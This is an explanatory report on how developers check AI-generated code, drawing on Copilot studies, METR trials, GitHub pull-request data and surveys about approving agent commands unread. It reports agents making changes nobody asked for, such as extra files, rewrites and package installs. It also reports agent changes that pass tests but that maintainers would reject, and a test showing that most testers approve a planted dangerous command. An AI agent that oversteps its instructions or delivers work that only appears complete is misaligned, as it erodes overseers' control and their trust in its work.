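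This kind of check is quick but not careless. Two participants deliberately checked that suggested functions existed, and one of them caught and corrected a wrong name without losing their train of thought. They had made most of the decision before the suggestion appeared. But the comparison is only as good as the line the programmer had in mind. Someone who would have joined the pieces of the login command together themselves will think the flawed version is right.

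In exploration, the programmer doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. Participants typically described what they wanted in a comment and then opened a panel with up to ten alternatives. They checked these far more thoroughly, reading line by line, running the code, looking up documentation, and using tools that find certain errors automatically. In total, the 20 participants spent 248.6 minutes in exploration and 104.7 minutes in acceleration.

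Running the code took up a larger share of checking time in acceleration than in exploration. Barke and colleagues point out that code in exploration is often too incomplete to run, and that reading it takes so long that other checks make up a smaller share of the time. They conclude that programmers in exploration choose checks that help them understand the code, while those in acceleration choose checks that quickly show whether it works.

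Longer checking didn't always produce understanding, though. Several participants thought a command was reliable when it appeared in many of the ten alternatives. One, who had never used the library, felt "pretty confident" after seeing that every suggestion called the same function. This participant said afterwards that they could now use the library effectively but didn't understand it any better. Because one model wrote all ten alternatives, a mistake it makes consistently would look like agreement. Readers of Stack Overflow had a similar problem when they found the same insecure code repeated across answers.

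Another participant accepted code that opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to the file. They couldn't find the cause, spent a long time adding unrelated code, and never finished the task. A third, stuck on a different error, said code they hadn't written was much harder to read, and they would rather make their own mistakes because they would at least understand them.

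Barke and colleagues sorted what people were doing into modes by interpretation, so another team might have drawn the line elsewhere. Their theory also fit five videos of programmers streaming their work, but this is a fairly weak test because one of the researchers did the sorting with the categories they already had.

If they are right, average checking times combine two different kinds of checking. A programmer may need only two seconds to check a line they were about to type anyway, but more than several minutes to check code that uses an unfamiliar library. Verdi and colleagues' trained reviewers needed about 25 minutes per snippet. Checking time is mainly useful for showing what a programmer can't have done. For example, someone who accepted a long, unfamiliar suggestion after two seconds and never went back to it can't have tested it.

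The study also suggests a possible explanation for GitHub's finding that acceptance rises with experience. Three of the 20 participants had switched Copilot off before the study because its constant suggestions distracted them. If people who dislike the suggestions stop using Copilot, the average acceptance rate among the remaining users could rise even if no individual's rate changes.

### Predicting the decision without seeing the code

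If developers judge each suggestion on its merits, their decisions should be hard to predict without looking at the suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to predict decisions this way. They used 66,329 suggestions (66,239 in the body of the paper) that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected on 12 projects over six months.

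The researchers trained a small neural network on twelve pieces of information. Seven described the developer's previous week, such as the share of suggestions accepted and the average length of suggestions received. Four described the project in the same way, and the last was the version of the code editor. None described the suggestion the developer was about to see. The network learned from the earliest 80% of the records and then predicted the decisions in the remaining 20%.

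The network correctly predicted whether developers would accept a suggestion 97.3% of the time. The published results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a harder test with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, where always making the same prediction would score 50%, the network scored 92.2%.

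The editor version was the most important predictor of whether these developers accepted a suggestion, which suggests an explanation other than habit. Without it, accuracy in the balanced test fell by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 3.9 points without the developer's own past acceptance rate. The company wouldn't disclose which language model produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editor versions went with newer model versions, so the researchers used the editor version as a stand-in for the model version. Developers accepted more suggestions from the older versions. According to the company, the libraries its developers used kept changing and the model's training data lagged behind, so the suggestions became less useful.

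If that is correct, much of what the network learned was when the suggestions were good. Developers who reject more suggestions when the quality drops are exercising some judgment, and a network can predict the increase in rejections from the version number. But the explanation comes from the company, and other things could have changed with the version, such as how often the editor interrupted people or how new the tool felt.

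The developer's past acceptance rate is ambiguous too. Someone who presses Tab without thinking will have a high rate from one week to the next, but so will someone who reads every line while writing routine code, which Copilot-style tools do well. A reviewer who rejects 95% of suggestions is as predictable as someone who accepts nearly everything. Even without any of the seven facts about the developer, the network scored 85.3% in the balanced test. This may be partly because it still had the whole project's acceptance rate, which, with only about nine developers per project, gives some information about each of them.

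Al Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among their nine regular users. The best predictor of whether a developer would accept a suggestion was how many they had accepted recently, which the researchers call a momentum effect. Their predictions were much less accurate. Here too, the effect may reflect developers doing the same sort of work from one suggestion to the next.

What a developer is doing when a suggestion appears also affects whether they accept it, whatever its quality. In Mozannar and colleagues' study, programmers accepted only 10.7% of the suggestions that appeared while they were still writing a prompt. They were probably ignoring the rest, not judging them to be bad. Al Awad and colleagues found that developers typing quickly without pauses were less likely to accept a suggestion than those typing slowly or in bursts. A model can therefore predict many rejections from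 the developer's activity, without any information about their standards.

Habit may still play a part. To test this, researchers would need to give the same developers good and bad suggestions in similar circumstances and see whether they accepted the bad ones less often. Jiang and colleagues' records don't identify which suggestions were flawed, so they can't be used for this test.

### Why the same acceptance rate can hide different judgment

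Some simple algebra shows what is missing. Let p be the share of suggestions that contain a flaw, d the chance that the developer rejects a flawed suggestion, and f the chance that the developer rejects a sound one. The developer accepts a flawed suggestion with probability 1 − d, so flawed code that gets through makes up p(1 − d) of everything shown. By the same reasoning, sound code that gets through makes up (1 − p)(1 − f). Add the two together and the result is the acceptance rate. The flawed share of the accepted code is therefore:

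```
             p(1 − d)
-----------------------------
 p(1 − d)  +  (1 − p)(1 − f)
```

Suppose two developers, Ana and Ben, each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 300 are flawed, so p is 0.30. These numbers are invented for illustration. Ana rejects 66% of both the flawed and the sound suggestions. Ben rejects 90% of the flawed ones and 55.7% of the sound ones.

| | Ana (d = 0.66, f = 0.66) | Ben (d = 0.90, f = 0.557) |
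|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted, out of 300 | 102 | 30 |
| Sound suggestions accepted, out of 700 | 238 | 310 |
| Acceptance rate | 34% | 34% |
| Flawed share of accepted code | 30% | about 9% |

Ana and Ben look identical in telemetry, but Ben accepts fewer than a third as many flawed suggestions as Ana, whose choices have no connection with whether the code is flawed. When 300 of every 1,000 suggestions are flawed, an acceptance rate of 34% is compatible with anywhere from zero to 88% of the accepted suggestions being flawed. The share is zero if a developer accepts only sound suggestions, and 88% if they accept all 300 flawed ones and only 40 of the others.

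A low acceptance rate isn't evidence of care either. When d and f are equal, the rejection terms cancel and the flawed share of the accepted code is p. A developer who accepts one suggestion in twenty at random ends up with the same proportion of flawed code as one who accepts nineteen in twenty at random, although with much less of it in total. To get the flawed share below p, a developer has to reject flawed suggestions more often than sound ones.

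Rejecting a sound suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake, so f isn't an error rate. Ben may have wanted a different design or been in the middle of a thought. The Microsoft teams also say that a correct edit can be unwanted, and that the best response is sometimes to suggest nothing.

Using a single value of d is also a simplification, because Ben might catch nearly every suggestion that would crash the program but almost none that would let a stranger log in. Developers also often check code after accepting it, so a fair measure of d would count a flaw that Ben fixes ten minutes later as caught.

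By the same algebra, a rising acceptance rate can have three causes, so it is hard to interpret. Developers may find more of the sound suggestions useful, which lowers f, or become less careful about flawed ones, which lowers d. The model may also make fewer flawed suggestions, which lowers p and raises the rate if developers are at least somewhat good at spotting flaws. GitHub tells managers that a rising rate is a sign of trust and usefulness. That fits the first and third causes well, but more trust could also make developers less careful.

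Telemetry provides only the acceptance rate, but the equation has three unknowns. To find d and f, researchers have to know which suggestions are flawed, so they must either plant the flaws themselves or inspect the code closely enough to find them.

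## What changes when an agent hands over a whole change?

A Copilot suggestion appears at the cursor, in code already on the mind of the developer, who can dismiss it with one keystroke. A coding agent works for minutes or hours and then presents a diff that may touch a dozen files, including some the developer has never opened. The developer has to work out what the agent was trying to do in each file and whether the pieces fit together. The programmers Barke and colleagues saw accepting lines almost at once could compare each suggestion with a line they already had in mind, but hardly any developer has every line of a whole change in mind before seeing it.

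Accepting only part of the change is difficult too. VS Code puts an Undo button beside each edit, but the edits often depend on one another, so undoing one can break others.

A larger change is also more likely to contain a flaw. If a change consists of 40 edits, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that all 40 are sound is 0.98^40, or about 45%, even though the reviewer sees 49 sound edits for every flawed one on average. These numbers are invented, and real flaws tend to cluster, but an agent can get nearly every edit right and still deliver a flawed change more often than not.

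If the change arrives as a pull request, one person may have asked the agent for it and another may approve the merge. Often the same person does both, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone reviewed the change independently.

### A trial with developers who knew their projects

The best-known experiment on developers working this way comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. De Moor and colleagues cited it when warning against treating acceptance rates as a measure of productivity. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

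Each developer listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic has since replaced.

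The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Cursor's logs for 13 of the developers show that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. When they rejected one, they tried another prompt or gave up. One said he "wasted at least an hour" on a task before reverting everything and doing it by hand. In the survey, 75% said they read every line of AI-generated code. All said they had to modify it, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

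The researchers also labelled screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. On 44 recorded tasks where developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. That is about 11 minutes of a two-hour task, which seems short for people who read every line and often make major changes. The figure probably leaves out some checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately. It also includes the roughly one in six tasks where developers used no AI. But developers may also have looked over every line without examining any of them, and a screen recording can't show the difference.

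The developers' checking does seem to have worked. Becker and colleagues judged the pull requests to be of similar quality with and without AI, and the developers spent about as long on revisions after review either way. But these developers were unusually well placed to review the code. One explained that a particular line had to stay because the project needed to handle an odd case for older versions, which the AI had not accounted for. A reviewer without that knowledge would have taken the deletion for a harmless cleanup.

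METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took 18% less time for the 10 developers from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the 47 new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR calls the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join an experiment that would make them do half their work by hand, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably put off more people. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Tasks like that would have shown the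 largest time savings, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably greater than its estimates.

Some developers ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some also said the quality of the finished work differed with and without AI. A faster result could therefore come from better tools or from less checking.

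### What experienced developers check

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, looked more closely at how people supervise agents. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers think aloud while using agents on their own projects for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. They also surveyed 99 developers, recruited by emailing 4,141 GitHub users connected with AI projects. All participants had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers deliberately favoured people who like these tools when recruiting for the survey, because they wanted to learn from those who use them most.

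The 13 participants gave the agent only a few steps at a time, typically about two per prompt. Two had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. One described a whole feature in a long prompt but told the agent to do only the first step. All eleven who were building something new, rather than just fixing faults, wrote the plan themselves, revised the agent's draft or had the agent polish their own.

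Planning like this makes review easier because it splits one large diff into several small ones and gives the developer something to compare each one with. That puts the developer closer to the acceleration mode that Barke and colleagues described.

Whether they then read the code depended on how well they knew the subject. Nine participants, working in their own field, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. (The paper is inconsistent about whether one of the nine was in their own field.) Three were working outside their field and didn't necessarily read the code. They watched what the agent was doing, refused some of the packages it tried to install, and judged the result by using the program. The remaining participant wrote his own code and used the agent to explain the existing program.

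One of those three, an experienced professional who reviewed the agent's plan and tested each stage, was building a login system and checked it through its user interface. Nothing in the study suggests that the login was faulty, but the flawed login in the first section would have passed that kind of check.

The paper's title is therefore a little too strong. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but such a pattern would be worrying, because they skipped the code in the area where they were least able to guess what might be wrong with it. The sessions may also make the participants look more careful than they usually are, because people probably check more carefully when researchers are watching.

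In the survey, developers said they had to modify the agent's code about half the time. Five said agents were suitable for producing finished code without changes or checking, while 23 said they were unsuitable. Eight said they avoided agents for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work, and nobody recommended them for it. One respondent said they would "read every line of code before accepting". These answers may not match what developers do in practice, though. In the METR trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI was saving them time.

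Reviewers also have to look for changes nobody asked for. Eight of the 13 participants said agents might do more than they were told, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unnecessary packages. One of the nine who read every diff disliked how the agent kept changing things "without me actually understanding what's going on".

### What happens to agents' pull requests on GitHub

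Larger studies use GitHub, where the record of a public pull request shows who commented, who approved it and when someone merged it. Many rely on a collection called AIDev, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes as 932,791 pull requests by coding agents, identified from the agents' account names, labels and other traces. Most of these studies use a smaller set of 33,596 from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex wrote 65% of the smaller set and Anthropic's Claude Code just over 1%, so an average across it mostly describes Codex as people used it in 2025.

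*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed pull requests in AIDev's projects with at least 500 stars. Developers had merged 6,774 of them (61%). No human had commented on 1,249 of the closed pull requests (11%), though someone may still have read those changes carefully and had nothing to add.

The 61% merge rate is hard to interpret because the records start only when a pull request is opened. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that AIDev doesn't distinguish agents that submitted work on their own from agents that a developer invoked. A developer might spend a morning correcting an agent before opening the pull request, or might discard three attempts and submit the fourth. Either way, the developer has already done most of the reviewing, and GitHub has no record of it. The merge rate can therefore be much higher than the share of first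 attempts that were acceptable.

AIDev also has limited data for comparing agents' work with people's. According to *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), it contains only 6,618 pull requests by people and lacks the comments, reviews and commits (the saved steps in a change) for them. The researchers had to collect these themselves before they could compare the two groups.

The studies agree that agents' pull requests merge faster, but not on how much faster. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyzed GitHub records and found that projects merged agents' work several times faster than human work and discussed it less, even allowing for its length. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merges, but it found more comments on agents' work, and both differences were negligible overall.

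Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as a comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) separates comments that steer an agent from other human review and from exchanges with automated tools. If a reviewer writes "rename this function" and the agent does it, the comment both criticizes the code and instructs the agent. Twenty such comments on a pull request may mean that the review was very thorough, or only that the agent needed twenty prompts.

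A fast merge is just as ambiguous. The change may have been small, the person who prompted the agent may have checked it beforehand, or nobody may have looked. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that merge times for agents' work stayed roughly stable from one quarter to the next, which doesn't fit well with its suggestion that reviewers may be getting faster as they get used to that work.

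*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that in mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the figure for human-written pull requests, which stayed at about 14%. Projects seem to have merged agents' work unchecked at first, then started treating it like anyone else's.

That is encouraging, but it depends on what counts as review. When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads it and approves it, a researcher could see the developer either as reviewing a machine's work or as approving their own. The analysis found that 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent, while the comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if they count as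 the author.

The same paper cites an earlier study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. Both findings could be right. If a project starts requiring approval for every pull request, fewer go without review, but reviewers may also become less careful, and GitHub records an approval however careful they were.

### How often is a whole change good enough to merge?

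In the previous section, p was the share of suggestions with a flaw. Reviewers of whole changes need a rough idea of the share of those changes that have a flaw, but the GitHub merge rates can't provide it because they include reviewers' mistakes. To estimate it, researchers need to have agents attempt known tasks and have qualified people judge the results.

In a study published in March, METR (2026) had project maintainers review agents' changes for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source projects that researchers grade by running tests. The maintainers would have refused to merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't present the result as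 a limit on what agents can do. The result does show that passing the tests was a poor reason to merge.

In the earlier example, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the flawed share of accepted work from about 9% to about 18% for Ben, the careful developer, and from 30% to 50% for Ana. But 0.5 may be too high for flaws alone, because some of the changes that maintainers refuse are badly organised rather than faulty.

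Newer agents do better on tests of correctness, and benchmark designers have responded by raising the standard. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argue that correctness is now the minimum and that the question is whether a maintainer would merge the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, for which more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

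The prompts given to agents leave some requirements unstated, as a colleague's request would. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of a program when the same bug also exists in a parallel part. A thorough agent fixes both. If the agent fixes only one, the diff still looks good, and a reviewer can notice the omission only by knowing the project or searching it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, and the other six models in the comparison scored below 30%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

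The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. A solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero, and any other gets a weighted score based on which of the listed criteria it meets. No solution can score more than 100%, so if every attempt counts equally, at least 49.1% of attempts must have met the essential requirements. The true share is probably higher, because some of those attempts will have lost marks on less important criteria.

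A human contributor would not necessarily score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the model answer differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's audits often found cases the original code did not handle. In one task, an AI agent found a vulnerability in code that human maintainers had accepted.

Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%. The model answers now alter 67% more files and 89% more lines on average, which fits the idea that larger changes are harder to get right. But Cognition also added 43% more essential requirements, so the size of the changes can't explain the whole drop.

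Google DeepMind's figures from its own engineering are consistent with this. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People may still have reviewed the other 12%, since a person can review a change without helping to make it.

### How much can one person review in a day?

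An agent doesn't get tired, and a developer can run several. Suppose a developer has three agents, and each finishes one 300-line change an hour for eight hours. That makes 24 changes and 7,200 lines. The numbers are assumptions, but not extravagant ones for someone who works this way. The time needed to review them depends heavily on the pace:

| Pace of review | Time per change | Time for 24 changes |
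|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues' developers, on projects they knew well | about 11 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| Verdi and colleagues' trained reviewers, on short C++ snippets | about 25 minutes | 10 hours |
| Reading all 300 lines at an assumed 400 lines an hour | 45 minutes | 18 hours |

The 11 minutes is probably too low, since the developers in the trial wrote part of each change themselves and knew their projects as well as anyone. The 25 minutes is the combined effort of several people, but it covered only a security check of a snippet, not of a change spread over several files. A developer who reviews 400 lines an hour falls ten hours behind every day, even with no time spent writing prompts.

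To review 7,200 lines in eight hours, the developer would have to read 900 lines an hour, or one every four seconds. With only two hours for review, the developer would have to read one line a second. By comparison, the programmers in Mozannar and colleagues' study spent about three seconds on each suggestion.

Revisions add to the total. If half the changes go back to the agent, and each revised version again has an even chance of passing, a change needs two reviews on average before someone can merge it. A second review is usually quicker because the reviewer can concentrate on what has changed, so the total would rise from 18 hours to between 18 and 36.

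The same figures show why a developer might be tempted to skim. Suppose a task would take two hours by hand, the average in the METR trial, and the developer keeps half of the agent's changes and throws the rest away. Each change then saves an average of one hour before review. A 45-minute review uses up three-quarters of that saving, while an 11-minute review uses up less than a fifth. If the quicker review lets more flaws through, somebody else loses time to them weeks later, and the developer's own records show only the time saved.

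Developers can reduce how much they have to review by asking for less at a time. Huang and colleagues' participants approved a few steps at a time, which keeps the diffs small but also keeps the person at the screen. Another way is to have the agent work for longer and submit fewer changes. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an 11-hour unattended run in which Google's model looked for ways to speed up one of the company's own open-source projects, which has nearly 800 source files and 17,000 tests. In the morning, the engineers reviewed six optimisations, shipped two and rejected four. The two they shipped made part of the software about 40% faster in long sessions and its first loading 21% faster. Six changes are few enough for a person to study properly, but this was a demonstration for a product launch, and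 an ordinary team might have had less time to spend on them.

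## How often do developers approve code they do not understand, and why?

A developer with 24 changes to review in a day will probably fall behind or approve some changes they only partly understand. To find out how often developers approve code this way, researchers have to ask them what they understood or test them.

### What agent users say about the code they approve

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Half admitted to sometimes approving an agent's code without fully understanding it because rewriting it would take too long. Some 46% worried that others would hold them responsible for code they did not fully understand or that no longer felt like theirs, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents write.

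The 50% is a share of developers, so it doesn't show how much code they approve this way. Someone who did it once last month and someone who does it every afternoon could both agree with "sometimes". The statement also gives only one reason for doing it, so developers who do it because the tests pass, or because the agent is usually right, could truthfully disagree. The share who ever approve code they don't fully understand is therefore probably above half.

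Wu and colleagues collected responses over five weeks in August and September 2026. They recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Respondents could earn US$6 for a valid response, and paid online surveys attract bots and people who only want the money. Of 583 submissions, they kept 203. They first removed 122, mostly because they were incomplete, duplicated or failed attention checks. They then removed 251 responses from the LinkedIn group that took under 13 minutes; the median time in their pilot was 24 minutes. Finally, they read 38 suspicious responses and rejected seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:".

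Such strict screening was probably necessary, but it may have made the sample more careful than agent users in general, since people who rush through a survey might also rush when reviewing code. The sample is also unrepresentative in other ways. About 64% of respondents lived in the United States, half used agents every day, and people who had tried agents and given up were not eligible.

Respondents also rated how mentally demanding they found ten supervision activities. Understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written ranked highest, with 59% calling it very or extremely demanding. Finding this demanding was not significantly correlated with approving code they didn't understand. Developers were more likely to report approving such code if they found it demanding to monitor agents while doing something else (a correlation of 0.24) or to handle approval requests and other interruptions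 (0.22), or if they felt more pressure to keep up with others (0.21).

These correlations are weak, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both answers rank the developers in the same order. Squaring them shows that the two rankings share only 4% to 6% of their variation. The direction of cause and effect is also unclear. Busy developers may approve more code they don't understand, or developers who approve such code may then find their agents harder to supervise. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which alone could produce small correlations.

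The answers also depend on what each respondent counts as full understanding. The survey was anonymous and asked about recent work, which should have made the answers more accurate, but people probably still under-report habits that make them look careless. Still, developers' judgments of their own understanding have some value, since they roughly tracked performance in Oertel and colleagues' experiment.

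### Approving commands without reading them

Suppose an agent building the login page from the first section asks to read the file that holds the database password so it can test its work. If the developer clicks "Allow", the password usually goes to the company that runs the model, along with everything else the agent reads. The diff doesn't show this, so even a perfect review of the finished code would miss it.

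Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The share who often did so was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or outside services (36%). In total, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. This included 61% of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, and 67% of the others.

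That six-point difference could easily be chance. The careful reviewers' odds of approving actions this way were 23% lower, but the confidence interval runs from 59% lower to 42% higher. Careful reviewers could therefore be much more careful about actions too, but the survey shows that many of them still approve some actions without checking them. "At least one type" is also a broad measure, because it counts a developer who reads every deletion command but never checks web searches the same as one who checks nothing.

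Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to skip close review. Of the 147 who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice such as passwords written into generated code, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. After the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents and for how they were recruited, the odds were still 2.8 times as high (confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8). Developers of systems whose failure could injure people also approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often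 than other developers did.

Hearing about an accident is unlikely to make people careless. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and face more requests, and the adjustment may not fully account for this. Some developers may also know of an incident because they caused one. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that warning developers is enough, and it fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that instructions don't prevent automation bias.

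Approving a familiar command without reading it closely can be sensible, so the habit these answers describe isn't always a mistake. Many agents also let developers list in advance the actions that need no permission, but Wu and colleagues didn't ask about these lists. Usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are useful here because they include permission settings.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without manual approval in about 20% of their sessions, while those with about 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, whereas experienced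 users let the agent run, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. Similarly, 57% of respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Some experienced users probably do work this way, but interruptions are weak evidence of careful checking. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for interruptions, the largest group (32%) involved supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% from users who already had enough help to continue alone. The comparison is also between different people, and those who reach 750 sessions within a few months of signing up are enthusiasts who may have been willing to skip approvals from the start.

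Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of the permission requests they saw. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so approval could be the right answer nearly every time. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, however, so they don't approve everything it shows them. About half of the active users of the command-line version had also written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

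Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. For these testers and commands, this gives a direct estimate of about 0.14 for d, the chance that a person rejects something bad, as defined in the acceptance-rate section.

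Developers protecting their own work would probably reject more dangerous commands than the testers did. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where losing a file would not have mattered to them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had a reason to present human approval as weak. Even so, if developers rejected three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve more than half of them.

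### Two surveys with vendors behind them

A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, found that 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before committing it. ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reported the survey under the headline "Nearly half of software developers don't check AI-generated code". The survey doesn't show this, because a developer who checks nine changes out of ten would also fall outside the 48%.

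LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*, which was sponsored by CodeRabbit, a company that sells AI code review. Kerner (2026) described the report in the VentureBeat article *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The other 74% presumably include people who were fairly confident, so this doesn't mean that three-quarters didn't understand the code.

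In LeadDev's survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sonar's 48%. "Most or all" is less strict than "always", and a developer can commit code unchecked and still review it before merging. People also report on their colleagues differently from how they report on themselves.

Many respondents to LeadDev's survey reviewed code without fully understanding it. While 58% said they grasped the intent but not every detail, 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the system. This problem partly predates AI, since the Microsoft reviewers Bacchelli and Bird studied also struggled to understand their colleagues' changes.

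Sonar and CodeRabbit both earn money when companies worry about unreviewed code. That doesn't make the survey answers false, but it probably influenced which questions they asked and which results they highlighted. Wu and colleagues, who work at universities, found a similar level of unease. LeadDev asked who is accountable for a change in production when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it. This suggests that many developers are right to worry about having to answer for code they don't understand.

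### What people learn from code they did not write

Surveys record what developers think they understand, while experiments can compare people who had AI help with people who didn't. Shen and Tamkin, working at Anthropic, ran one of the more careful experiments for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which could write a full, correct answer to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible, then gave all 52 a quiz on Trio to complete without AI.

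The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%, a statistically significant gap (p = 0.01). The group with the assistant took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them unaided. Five participants in Oertel and colleagues' study similarly said that their own mistakes while writing a program had shown them where to look for planted ones.

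In two pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the comparison group used AI when they weren't supposed to, even after the researchers made the rule against it stricter. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings to confirm that participants were complying.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings of the group with the assistant and sorted people by how they had used it:

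| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
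| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Weighted by the number of people, these scores average about 69% for the twelve participants in the last three rows, the same as the group without AI, and about 33% for the twelve in the first three rows. So the 17-point gap seems to come entirely from the half of the AI group who left the thinking to the assistant.

The participants chose how to use the assistant, though, and a curious person might both ask more questions and score higher with any tool. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% score comes from only two people. To find out whether asking questions protects understanding, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask them.

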